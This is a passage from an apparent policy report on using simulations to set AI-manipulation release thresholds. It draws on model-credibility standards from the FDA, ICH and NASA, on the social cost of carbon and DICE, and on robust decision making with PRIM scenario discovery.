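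Each goal has several possible levels. For physical tests, the manufacturer might compare the model with one sample of the device, with several samples, or with enough samples for a statistical analysis. High model risk calls for the last of these. The FDA recommends that manufacturers justify their plan before collecting the evidence and judge afterwards whether the evidence is adequate. A manufacturer that misses a goal can still argue that the model is good enough, and one consideration is how far the predictions are from the safety limit.

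### The FDA, ICH and NASA standards

Two other standards use similar ratings. The first comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The second is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024).

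| Standard | Current version | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 | 2018 | Physics-based models of medical devices |
| FDA device guidance | November 2023 | Physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models of medical devices |
| ICH M15 | January 2026 | Models in drug development, including agent-based models and AI |
| NASA-STD-7009B | March 2024 | Models of all types used by NASA |

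The FDA's device guidance covers more kinds of evidence than V&V 40. According to Pathmanathan, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model against new, well-controlled laboratory tests. The FDA lists eight kinds of evidence, including data from living subjects, comparisons between simulated and real populations, and whether the model reproduces known behaviour that its builders did not program into it. But the guidance excludes purely statistical or machine-learning models. An agent-based model with explicit rules might count as mechanistic and so fall within it, but a language-model simulation would be hard to fit in.

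ICH M15 has no such restriction. The FDA issued it as non-binding guidance in June 2026, as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, and it took effect in the European Union in July. Drug developers rate the model's influence on the decision, the consequence of a wrong decision and the model risk as low, medium or high, and justify each rating. If the model is the only evidence for a decision, its influence should generally be rated high. The consequence rating combines how bad the harm would be with how likely a wrong decision is to cause it. EMA also recommends that developers write down their planned analysis and its pass criteria before they see the data. Validation against independent data is generally encouraged and can be essential for some uses.

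NASA developed its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. It rates influence and consequence from 1 to 5 and combines them in a grid of 25 boxes. A model that falls in one of the six red boxes is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. For models in the yellow boxes, managers and a technical authority decide how much of the standard to apply. Models in the green boxes have no pressing need for it.

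NASA then assesses the model and its results on 11 factors, such as the origin of the data, validation, uncertainty and outside review. Each factor gets a level from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. NASA advises against combining the levels, so a well-managed program can't make up for missing validation. The levels describe the evidence and the care taken in producing it. In a presentation on an earlier version of the standard, NASA (2010) said the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". Five of NASA's ten centres initially objected to adopting the standard.

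### A simulator that replaced animal trials

An artificial pancreas supplies insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, using readings from a glucose sensor to control an insulin pump. Researchers would ordinarily test the control program on animals before people, but researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace the animal trials. It had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also simulated sensor errors and the way pumps deliver insulin.

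The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008, according to Cobelli (2022), one of its developers. Three months later, the Virginia team received approval for a human trial on the basis of simulated tests alone. The University of Virginia reported that this reduced development time from several years to six months.

The simulator's main validation was that its virtual patients' glucose levels fluctuated after meals much as real patients' did. Researchers can repeat that comparison as often as they like by giving patients a measured meal and tracking their glucose. The simulator also covered only meals and insulin, and its developers didn't need it to predict everything about a patient's health.

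In V&V 40's terms, the simulator had a high influence on the decision to begin human trials because it replaced the animal evidence. However, an error would have had smaller consequences than if the FDA had used the simulator to approve the artificial pancreas for sale, because doctors still had to test the device on a small number of people and could discover problems before it reached the public. An influence simulation used to suggest experiments would have a similar role, but if it were used to set a release threshold, no such trial would follow.

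### An influence simulation in two contexts of use

Suppose a developer has a simulator that estimates how many people a campaign would win over. The developer could use it to set a release threshold by finding the value of p at which a campaign with an audience of a million would win over 200,000 people. Laboratory experiments would measure p for each new AI model, but only the simulator would estimate from p how many people the campaign would win over.

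Alternatively, researchers might have 20 campaign scenarios and enough money to test five on people. They could use the simulator to choose the five, and the experiments would provide the evidence about persuasion.

The simulator's influence on the threshold is high by EMA's rule. On NASA's scale, it would be 5 if there were no other evidence, or 4 if there were plenty of data from similar campaigns or credible results from another simulator. The consequence is also high if the threshold marks severe harm. NASA's examples of consequences are injuries, damaged equipment, delays and costs, so a regulator would have to define its own scale for manipulation, which is the value judgement in premise 4. If the regulator rated the consequence 4 or 5, the threshold would fall in a red box at either level of influence.

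For the shortlist, the simulator might still be the only basis for choosing between scenarios, so its influence on that choice could also be 5. But the immediate consequence of a bad choice is a less useful experiment. NASA's grid puts an influence of 5 in a green box if the consequence is negligible and in a yellow box if it is minor.

NASA has each project set its own goals for the evidence. The table lists suggested goals for both uses. It combines NASA's two data factors into one and its two review factors into another, and it omits the factors for managing the work.

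| Factor | To set the threshold | To draw up the shortlist | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Tests of the whole program, including cases with known answers | Tests of the main parts | Methods that modellers can apply now to everything except the language model |
| Data | Measured values of p and m for the relevant people and topics | Plausible ranges | Measurements of persuasion on some topics, but only guesses for m |
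| Validation | Accurate predictions of spread in several real campaigns | A realistic mechanism and some success in ranking known effects | Mixed results for ranking effects, and no good test of spread |
| Applicability | Validation close to the level of persuasive power in the threshold | Scenarios that the simulated people can act out realistically | Experiments with current AI models and data from human campaigns |
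| Uncertainty | A range narrow enough to choose a threshold | A list of the main unknowns | A range of 1.2% to 4% in the toy model |
| Robustness | A global sensitivity analysis that includes the language model and its prompts | Similar shortlists with several language models and prompts | A few partial analyses, some with very large effects |
| Review | An outside team that reproduces the results | Comments from colleagues | No published threshold for anyone to review |

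Verification is the easiest of these. A modeller can replace the language model with the toy model's rules, give every convert 40 new listeners and a 2% chance of persuading each one, and check that the average total is 100,000. If it isn't, the program has a bug. The test doesn't show whether a language model behaves like a person, which is a question for validation.

Validation is the largest gap. Level 1 on NASA's scale requires a clearly stated purpose and a sound design. Level 2 also requires results that agree with measurements from a similar system, and level 4 requires agreement with measurements from the real system over its whole range of operation. The simulation that has best matched a field experiment so far was about news recommendations and did not include simulated people influencing each other. For onward spread, existing simulators would therefore reach level 1 at most.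 That could be enough for the shortlist, but it is far too low for the threshold.

Applicability would remain a problem even if validation improved, because the data will usually come from less persuasive AI models than those the threshold is meant for. NASA also considers how closely a proposed use resembles earlier uses of the same simulation. A first use can't score above level 1 on this measure, and that limit would apply to the first release threshold based on any influence simulator.

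NASA's robustness factor rates how well modellers know what their results depend on, so a simulation could get a high level even if its results were too unstable to set a risk threshold. For example, a developer could get a high level by showing thoroughly that the answer changes whenever a persona is written as a list.

The distance between the prediction and the limit matters too. If a simulator predicts that a particular AI model will win over 20,000 people and the limit is 200,000, the prediction could be too low by a factor of nearly ten without changing the decision. A threshold has no such margin, because it is defined as the value of p at which the predicted total equals the limit. If the simulator underestimates the total at that value by any amount, the real total will exceed the limit.

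A developer might try to lower the model's influence rating by combining the simulation with expert judgement. This works only if the experts have evidence of their own. If they see the simulator's estimate of 100,000 and then give a similar number, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the simulation itself. A regulator could ask the experts to record their estimates before seeing the simulated result.

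For the shortlist, the simulator only has to do better than the alternatives. Choosing five of the 20 scenarios at random would miss the most dangerous one 75% of the time, so even a fairly weak simulator could help. But it might consistently miss certain dangers, for instance because developers trained the language model to be harmless. The researchers could let experts who haven't seen the simulation choose two of the five scenarios. They should also avoid treating the 15 untested scenarios as safe, because they would then be using the simulator for a much more consequential decision than the one they had assessed it for.

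### Whether the standards depend on stable laws

Someone could object that these standards suit engineering but not society. ASME limits V&V 40 to physics-based models, and the FDA's device guidance excludes purely data-driven ones. The material in a medical device will crack under the same loads next year as it does today, and engineers can break as many samples as they can afford, but people learn from earlier campaigns and react to published forecasts. NASA's highest level of validation may also be unattainable, because it would require testing a very manipulative AI in a real society.

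The central rule is that more consequential uses need more evidence. It applies to any subject and requires neither stable laws nor repeatable tests. Regulators already apply it beyond physics. ICH M15 covers agent-based models and machine learning, and the FDA also used the rule in its 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development. BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the FDA's example of an AI model used to decide whether patients at risk of a life-threatening side effect stay in hospital or go home. The FDA considers the model's influence high because the model alone determines how doctors monitor the patient, and the consequence high because a patient wrongly sent home could be in danger.

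Engineers can't always run repeatable tests of a whole system either. NASA relies on models more than most industries do because many of its missions are one of a kind and it can rarely test complete systems in the conditions they will face, according to the handbook that accompanies its standard (NASA, 2026). However, engineers can test many of a spacecraft's parts on the ground, and they understand the physics that connects those parts.

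Researchers could test parts of an influence simulation in the same way, for example by measuring how often people repeat an argument and how often their friends accept it. But they know much less about how to combine the parts. Simulated people who are accurate individually can still be wrong as a group, as in the example of Ann and Ben. Good tests of the parts would therefore support a threshold less strongly than they support a prediction about a spacecraft.

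The reply is right about the rule, but the rule can't supply missing evidence. Under the rule, current simulators aren't good enough to justify the threshold, but they can be used for the shortlist with modest evidence. Both conclusions are useful, and neither assumes that people are as predictable as metal.

The objection does justify adding an expiry date for validation to the standards. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's results agree with the data. For an influence simulation, that range should include time. A simulator that correctly predicted campaigns in 2025 might be outside its domain in 2027, because people will have had two more years' experience of AI-written arguments. A regulator could require a new test every year and whenever a platform makes a major change.

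The handbook also says that an AI model's validation data should be independent of its training data, but NASA points out that even developers who publish a model's weights often don't publish its training data. A modeller who builds a simulation on a language model may therefore be unable to rule out that it is reproducing training data about the campaign used in the test.

### Reporting and accountability

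Social simulation has reporting standards of its own. Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol in 2006 because readers often couldn't reconstruct an agent-based model from its published description. A modeller using it states the model's purpose, the kinds of agents and their characteristics, the order of events, the ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, the outside data and the exact rules.

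An ODD description of the toy model would have to state that each listener has a 2% chance of accepting the message, whether it comes from the AI or from a friend. A reviewer could then question that assumption, which determines whether the threshold is 2.2% or 4%. For a language-model simulation, the description would need the exact model version, every prompt and the settings that control randomness. Even then, readers wouldn't know why the agents responded as they did, and they couldn't repeat the study if the company withdrew that version.

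A model can have a complete ODD description and still be bad. TRACE documentation, which also comes from ecology, covers the evidence that a model is good enough for its purpose. Modellers explain the problem they want to solve and report on the quality of their data, their tests of the program, their sensitivity analysis and how well the results match data they did not use to build the model. They keep a record as they work, so reviewers can see which versions they tried and rejected. This would help with an influence simulator, because a developer could otherwise try ten versions and publish the one with the lowest estimate.

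Neither ODD nor TRACE specifies who should check the work or who is responsible if it is wrong. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for using language-model simulations in public decisions: policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, the people in the simulated population should help to design, check and interpret the simulation, and there should be clear accountability for its use.

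Luo and colleagues propose three accountability measures. The official record should identify who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation. People affected by the decision should have a formal way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and validated a simulation, who should interpret it, and where it has succeeded or failed in use, and to update these reports with each new application.

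Independent validation matters most for setting a threshold, because the developer has an incentive to produce a low estimate. The diabetes simulator may be a precedent. A diagram in Cobelli's presentation shows a separate research centre holding a full copy of the simulator, and virtual trials that return a yes or no for an investigator's control program. An outside body could likewise hold an influence simulator and run it with the persuasive effects that developers measure.

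Such an arrangement could also reduce a danger that Luo and colleagues raise. An accurate simulator of a population would help a regulator, but it would also help anyone seeking the most effective way to manipulate that population. Publishing every detail would make the simulator easier to check but also to misuse. An outside body could examine the complete program and publish its record of correct and incorrect predictions, without releasing the most effective campaigns it found.

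Public participation can improve an influence simulation, because people from a community that a campaign might target could notice that the simulated residents trust the wrong sources or never talk to their relatives. But Luo and colleagues go further and would count any disagreement between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. That is too strict for manipulation, which often works because people don't notice it. Someone who has changed their mind after a manipulative conversation may sincerely report that it had no effect, so the modellers also need to measure people's views before and after the conversation.

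Luo and colleagues also warn that once a simulated result enters an official record, it can become a reference point for later decisions, even if the researchers called it provisional. This risk applies even to the shortlist. Researchers might report that a scenario persuaded 100,000 simulated people only to explain why they chose to test it, and a regulator might quote the figure two years later when setting a limit. V&V 40 would then require a new assessment because the context of use has changed. The researchers could make this requirement harder to overlook by publishing only the ranking or by stating the permitted use wherever the number appears.

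## The precedent of climate economics models

The social cost of carbon is a well-known case of a government taking an official number from a disputed model of society. It puts a dollar value on the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and US agencies began using a standard figure for it in 2010 to evaluate regulations. The figure came from integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. Economists have argued for years about whether these models can justify a policy target. A developer who derived a risk threshold from an influence simulation would face many of the same objections.

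### How DICE works

The economist William Nordhaus developed the most widely used of these models, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), around 1990, and won a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this line of work. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe a recent version. It moves forward in five-year steps and links the economy to the climate like this:

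1. The world economy produces output from capital and labour.
2. Production causes emissions. Their size depends on output, on the emissions per dollar of output, and on the share of emissions that governments choose to cut.
3. Emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet. A doubling of CO2 eventually adds 3°C.
4. Warming destroys part of the output.
5. Discounting turns losses in later years into a cost today.

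The fourth step uses a damage function, a formula that converts warming into economic loss. With T as the warming in degrees Celsius since 1765, it amounts to

share of output lost = 3.1% × (T/3)²

A warming of 3°C costs 3.1% of output, and 4.5°C costs 7%. Barrage and Nordhaus got the 3.1% by adding three numbers: 1.6% from published studies of climate damage, 1% from a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of large ice sheets, and 0.5% chosen by judgement to allow for effects that the studies had missed.

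The fifth step affects the result most. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of $103 next year counts the same as a loss of $100 today. Most climate damage is decades away, so small differences in the rate have large effects. The last column gives the social cost of carbon in DICE for a ton emitted in 2020.

| Discount rate | Present value of $100 of damage in 100 years | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
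| 5% | $0.76 | $32 |
| 4% | $1.98 | $49 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $87 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $176 |
| 1% | $36.97 | $485 |

To calculate the social cost of carbon, a modeller can add some emissions in one year, see how much consumption the world loses in every later year, and discount the losses to the present. Influence simulators make the same comparison when they run a population with and without a campaign. DICE can also search for the emissions cuts that maximize total discounted welfare. At that optimum, cutting one more ton would cost as much as the damage it prevented. The warming that remains is the "optimal" warming, and some economists have proposed it as a policy target.

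### The official figures in the United States

In 2009, the US government set up an interagency working group to produce a standard estimate of the social cost of carbon. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) describes the group's method. The group ran DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE, under five scenarios for population, growth and emissions. For each model and scenario, it tried 10,000 values for how strongly the climate responds to CO2, for a total of 150,000 runs per discount rate. It then averaged the results, giving each model and scenario equal weight.

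The group's main figure used a rate of 3%. Pindyck (2013) notes in *Climate Change Policy* that the group chose this middle-of-the-road rate without taking a position on whether it was correct. The table gives the main estimates for a ton emitted in 2020.

| Estimate | Discount rate | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | 3% | $26 (2007 dollars) |
| Working group, 2016 | 3% | $42 (2007 dollars) |
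| The 2016 figure after inflation | 3% | $51 (2020 dollars) |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2023 | 2% | $190 (2020 dollars) |

The first estimate was $21 for a ton emitted in 2010. The 2016 figure would have been $12 at a discount rate of 5% and $62 at 2.5%.

The rise from $51 to $190 was partly due to a lower discount rate. In the latest DICE model, lowering the rate from 3% to 2% doubles the social cost of carbon, so a similar effect would explain roughly half of the increase in proportional terms. Newer climate models and damage estimates could explain the rest. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) revised all of these inputs and estimated $185 at a 2% rate, but its 90% range was $44 to $413.

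The federal government no longer has an official estimate of the social cost of carbon. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) justified this by saying that the uncertainties are "too great". *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

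Agencies that still have to calculate the social cost of carbon must follow a 2003 circular. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner*, the circular prescribes discount rates of 3% and 7% and counts only domestic effects. At 7%, $100 of damage a century from now is worth 12 cents today. Counting only domestic effects matters even more. In 2008, using a 3% rate for both estimates, the EPA put the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide at $40 for the whole world but $1 for the United States alone.

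The EPA is also repealing the regulations themselves. On 12 February 2026, it rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the legal foundation for most federal climate rules. The law firm Davis Polk expects the lawsuits over this to reach the Supreme Court. Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule* reports that the agency repealed its limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions in September.

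Official cost-benefit analyses have supported both regulation and repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* notes that the EPA found net economic benefits from its 2024 rules. The EPA's analysis of the 2026 repeal also found net benefits in three of four scenarios but, unlike the earlier analyses, left out the health effects of other air pollutants.

### How far the optimal warming moved

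Nordhaus (2018), in *Climate change*, a Nobel lecture, put the optimal warming at more than 3°C in 2100. That was far above the Paris Agreement, in which governments had undertaken to keep warming well below 2°C. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, asked whether the conflict came from DICE's method or from its inputs. They kept the method, started from a version with an optimum of 3.5°C, and changed seven inputs:

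- the carbon cycle, which had overstated how much CO2 stays in the air when total emissions are fairly low
- the response of temperature, which they adjusted to match larger climate models
- the damage function, which they raised from 2.1% of output at 3°C to 6.7%
- the discount rate
- emissions of other greenhouse gases, which they assumed would fall faster
- the date from which the world could remove more CO2 than it emits, which they moved from the next century to 2050
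- the speed of emissions cuts, which they limited to a feasible rate

For the discount rate, they used a formula that most climate economists accept:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, δ is the rate at which future welfare counts for less because it is in the future, and η measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people become richer. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 1.45 for η. In a survey of 173 experts, the median answers were 0.5% and 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's values give a discount rate of 4.4% and the experts' give 2.5%. A dollar of damage in 100 years is worth about 1.3 cents today at 4.4% and 8.5 cents at 2.5%.

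Hänsel and colleagues summarised the survey in two ways. They ran DICE once with the median δ and median η, and also ran it with each expert's pair of values and took the median of the 173 results. The table shows the optimal warming in 2100.

| Inputs changed so far | Nordhaus's discounting | Median of the 173 runs | Median δ and η |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except discounting | 3.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.4°C |
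| Carbon cycle, temperature response and damage | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| Other greenhouse gases as well | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.5°C |
| All | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.4°C |

With Nordhaus's discounting, the two corrections to the climate science lowered the optimal warming to just under 3°C, and the new damage function lowered it by another 0.8°C. The same model can therefore produce an optimum anywhere from 3.5°C to 1.4°C, and each change has a published source. Even with all the other changes made, the experts' disagreement about discounting alone spread the middle two thirds of the results from 1.2°C to 2.2°C.

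Nordhaus's own optimum has since fallen too. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at 2.6°C after adopting a new carbon cycle and nearly doubling their estimate of climate damage. They also found that a 2°C limit is worth its cost if the discount rate is 2% or if damage is three times as high as they assume. A government that had adopted 3.5°C as its target in 2018 would have had to lower it by almost a degree six years later, and the emissions from those years would already have been in the atmosphere.

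### Pindyck's objection and the replies

The economist Robert Pindyck considers integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he accepts that they help students and researchers think through how emissions, warming and the economy affect each other. He objects to economists using them to find the best policy, because the result looks like a scientific finding even though it depends on made-up inputs.

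Pindyck's main example is the damage function. Suppose 3°C of warming costs 3% of output. If damage grows with the square of the warming, 6°C costs 12%, and if it grows with the cube, 6°C costs 24%. Studies of past weather can't show which formula is right because they cover small changes over short periods, and no modern economy has experienced 5°C of warming. Pindyck adds that running the model thousands of times with different parameter values achieves nothing if both the ranges and the formula are arbitrary. Sensitivity analyses of influence simulators have the same limit.

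Pindyck also argues that modellers have enough freedom to get almost any answer they want. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 in 2011, while a 2007 review by the British economist Nicholas Stern implied more than $200, mainly because Stern used a much lower discount rate. Because the choice of discount rate largely determines the answer, Pindyck calls the model "almost a distraction". Barrage and Nordhaus similarly report that recent models agree closely once they use the same discount rate, but they count this in the models' favour. Such agreement is weak support if the models draw their damage estimates from the same few studies.

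Pindyck would instead ask experts directly about catastrophes. They might give a 20% chance that climate change reduces output by 10% in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% reduction and a 5% chance of a 50% reduction, for an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the tons of CO2 the world would have to cut gives a rough social cost of carbon. This estimate would still depend on guesses, but everyone could see what they were.

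Metcalf and Stock reply that regulators need a number for the value of lower emissions, and that leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that this value was too uncertain to include. A federal court overturned the decision in 2008 on the grounds that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a worldwide estimate of $14 and a domestic estimate of zero. 150,000 runs of three published models look fairly rigorous compared with averaging those two figures.

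Metcalf and Stock also doubted that a panel of experts would do better. Many of the experts have built their careers on these models, and outsiders could not reproduce a judgement that the panel reached in discussion. Officials also tend to balance such panels by political viewpoint. With a model, by contrast, others can change the assumptions. Nordhaus has published DICE's code since the first version, and Hänsel and colleagues could show exactly which inputs accounted for the difference between a 3.5°C target and the Paris Agreement's. Metcalf and Stock therefore wanted the government to treat estimating the social cost of carbon as an ongoing process, with outside review and an update about every five years.

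The history since then partly supports them. The National Academies reviewed the estimates in 2017, researchers followed the recommendations, and the official figure changed. But a government that opposed the process then ended it. Clark's guidance shares Pindyck's objection that uncertain dollar figures mislead the public. Pindyck, however, wanted to replace the models with a simpler estimate and thought the risk of catastrophe might justify strict emissions cuts. Clark wanted no estimate at all, which means that climate damage counts as zero in an analysis where every other cost is in dollars.

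The reply about implied numbers also applies to influence simulation. A developer who ignores onward spread because nobody has measured it has in effect set m to zero. Stating an assumed m of 40 would be better. But this is an argument for making the assumption explicit, which the toy formula already does. A simulator with thousands of language-model agents must provide more than a number, because its assumptions are much harder for an outsider to find and change than those of DICE, whose main equations fit on a few pages.

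Another difference is that a simulated threshold for manipulation would by itself determine whether a model needed safeguards, whereas the social cost of carbon was one item in a list of costs and benefits. Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation in which it had been the deciding factor. An error in the estimate therefore often made no difference to the decision.

### Deriving a target or meeting one

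Most of this dispute is about using a model to choose the target. Governments chose 2°C in negotiations. Economists can take that limit as given and use the same models to look for the cheapest way to stay below it. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), for instance, uses DICE this way.

This use is less demanding because the modeller no longer relies on the damage function to choose how much warming to allow. The modeller still needs to know the cost of cutting emissions, but Nordhaus calls that "simple stuff" compared with damage. Companies learn what a wind farm costs by building one. The discount rate still matters because it affects how much of the emissions cutting to postpone.

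Nordhaus objects that a fixed target ignores the cost of reaching it. A model can inform the political choice by estimating that cost. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate that the optimal policy requires a carbon price of $115 a ton by 2050, while a 2°C limit requires $200. They found a 1.5°C limit infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. A government can still prefer the lower limit despite these results, perhaps because it thinks the model underestimates how fast technology will improve.

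A legislature could divide the work on manipulation in the same way. Suppose it requires safeguards to halve the number of people a campaign wins over. In the toy model, halving the audience achieves this whatever m is. Making the message less persuasive also works, but p must fall by about 17% if m is 40 and 23% if m is 35. The developer would need a simulation, or at least an estimate of m, only to work out which option is cheaper.

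The difficulty is checking whether the safeguards worked. Governments can measure how much the planet has warmed and tighten their policies if a model was too optimistic, but nobody can count the people an AI campaign has persuaded with anything like that accuracy. A legislature could avoid this problem by setting its limit on p, which laboratories can measure. The level would then be an openly political choice, and simulations would inform it as carbon prices inform the choice of a temperature limit.

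### Climate models and influence simulators

An advocate of simulated thresholds might point out that governments used the social cost of carbon for years in spite of its flaws. The comparison favours climate models on most counts:

| | Climate economics | Influence simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Core mechanism | Physics that scientists have tested against measurements | Rules or language models, with no good test of onward spread |
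| Comparison between models | Projects in which many research groups run the same scenarios | Proposals for shared benchmarks |
| Data | Decades of measurements, and ice cores covering about 400,000 years | Experiments on individuals and a few records of sharing |
| Public review | Published code, reviews by scientific academies, court cases | No published threshold to review |
| Damage function | Disputed, and untested for large warming | None |

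The tested core makes it possible to find mistakes. Hänsel and colleagues could tell that the climate part of DICE was wrong by comparing it with better climate models, which had held up in a large comparison project. That correction alone moved the optimum by half a degree. Barrage and Nordhaus likewise report that their new carbon cycle reproduces the historical record closely but does badly for extremely large releases of CO2, so users know where not to trust it. If two influence simulators disagree about m, there is no established model that could show which is closer to the truth.

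A model's tested core can still be imprecise. Pindyck (2013) reports that the studies surveyed by the UN's climate panel in 2007 implied an average warming of 2.5°C to 3°C for a doubling of CO2, but also about a 5% chance of warming above 7°C. Metcalf and Stock say that some 35 years of research had done little to narrow the likely range. Unlike the physics, m may also change when somebody publishes a forecast.

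Neither climate economics nor influence simulation has a tested damage function, meaning a formula that converts a model's output into harm. In DICE, emissions lead to warming and warming leads to economic loss, and most of the argument is about the second link. The number of people persuaded in an influence simulation corresponds to the warming. Estimating harm from that number would require another formula for how 200,000 changed minds affect an election, a vaccination campaign or public order, and no influence simulator described so far contains one. Climate economists' targets differ by more than two degrees even though their estimates of warming are fairly reliable. Influence modellers would also have to work from an unreliable estimate of how far influence spreads.

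Influence researchers can test parts of their models sooner than climate economists can. A campaign lasts weeks or months, and researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI, whereas climate economists have only one planet to study and must wait decades to observe outcomes. A few years of well-designed experiments could therefore give influence simulations a tested account of how persuasion spreads. The link from changed beliefs to serious harm would take much longer to test, because events such as disputed elections are rare and have many causes.

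## Choosing policies that hold up across many simulated futures

Experiments on how persuasion spreads will take years, and companies will release many AI models in the meantime. Until the results come in, a regulator could simulate each possible policy under thousands of different assumptions and choose one that works acceptably under most of them. This is less demanding than using simulations to predict how many people a campaign will win over.

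### Models that stand in for reality and models that explore

The idea grew out of a dispute about combat simulations at the RAND Corporation. In April 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, Britain sent a task force that would take weeks to arrive. RAND researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying the simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of this insight if nobody could trust the predictions.

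Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, distinguishes consolidative models from exploratory ones, and RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) draws the same distinction. A consolidative model combines what is known about a system, and researchers can use it in place of the system once they have validated it. An exploratory model only shows what follows from a set of assumptions, which may be wrong. Bankes treats each run of an exploratory model as an experiment on the model, and the argument that researchers build from many runs as the real result of a study.

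One useful approach is to show that a conclusion holds even under the most favourable assumptions. In the toy model, the threshold is 20% even if nobody passes the message on, so a regulator can require safeguards at that level without knowing m. This approach can't show that a lower p is safe, because nobody knows how high m might be.

Bankes also warns that large policy models can give "an illusion of analytic certainty" and recommends using several simple models, each designed for one question, instead of one model that includes everything. For influence campaigns, that is a reason to explore the toy formula and its variants before building a simulator with thousands of language-model agents.

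### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making is the best-known method built on exploratory models. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, as opposed to better predictions. Analysts use it under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of its inputs. It has five steps:

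1. Frame the decision. Analysts and the people affected list the options, the uncertainties, the relationships that connect them, and the measures of success. For a persuasion campaign, the options might be safeguards, the main uncertainties p and m, the relationship A = Ep/(1 − pm), and the measures the number of people won over and the cost of the safeguards.
2. Run the model for each option in thousands of futures. A future is one combination of values for all the uncertain inputs.
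3. Search the results for the conditions in which an option fails.
4. Compare what each option gains and gives up under those conditions.
5. Revise the options, add new futures that might break them, and repeat.

For the third step, analysts often use an algorithm called PRIM (Patient Rule Induction Method). *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) explains that PRIM starts with a box containing every run. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The analyst then picks one of the resulting boxes based on its coverage and density. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to energy-planning software, defines coverage as the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density as the share of runs in the box that are failures.

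Suppose the option is to release an AI model without safeguards, and it fails if a campaign wins over more than 200,000 people. The audience is a million, p lies between 1% and 3%, and m between 10 and 60. If 10,000 runs are spread evenly over those ranges, the option fails in about 2,820 of them. Two possible boxes are:

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
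| p above 2% and m above 45 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100% | 53% |
| p above 2% and m above 35 | 2,500 | 2,270 | 91% | 80% |

The smaller box contains only failures but misses nearly half of them. The larger box is a better warning for a regulator who would accept some false alarms. Neither percentage is the probability that the option will fail, because the runs were spread evenly to explore the ranges, not to reflect how likely each value is.

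Real results can be harder to use. In a worked example from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs were of interest. The first box had a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, but it restricted six inputs, and few officials could keep six conditions in mind. Arzamasov adds that when there are few runs, the boxes depend largely on chance. The proposed remedy is to train a fast statistical model on the completed runs and use it to label many more points for PRIM. This cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. It would help with language-model simulations if the fast model approximates the simulation well.

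### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began a study of whether it could meet their needs until 2060. They could not agree on a single forecast of rainfall in a changing climate, so they created 23,508 futures, each combining a possible sequence of river flow with one of six scenarios for demand and one of two for how the reservoirs would operate.

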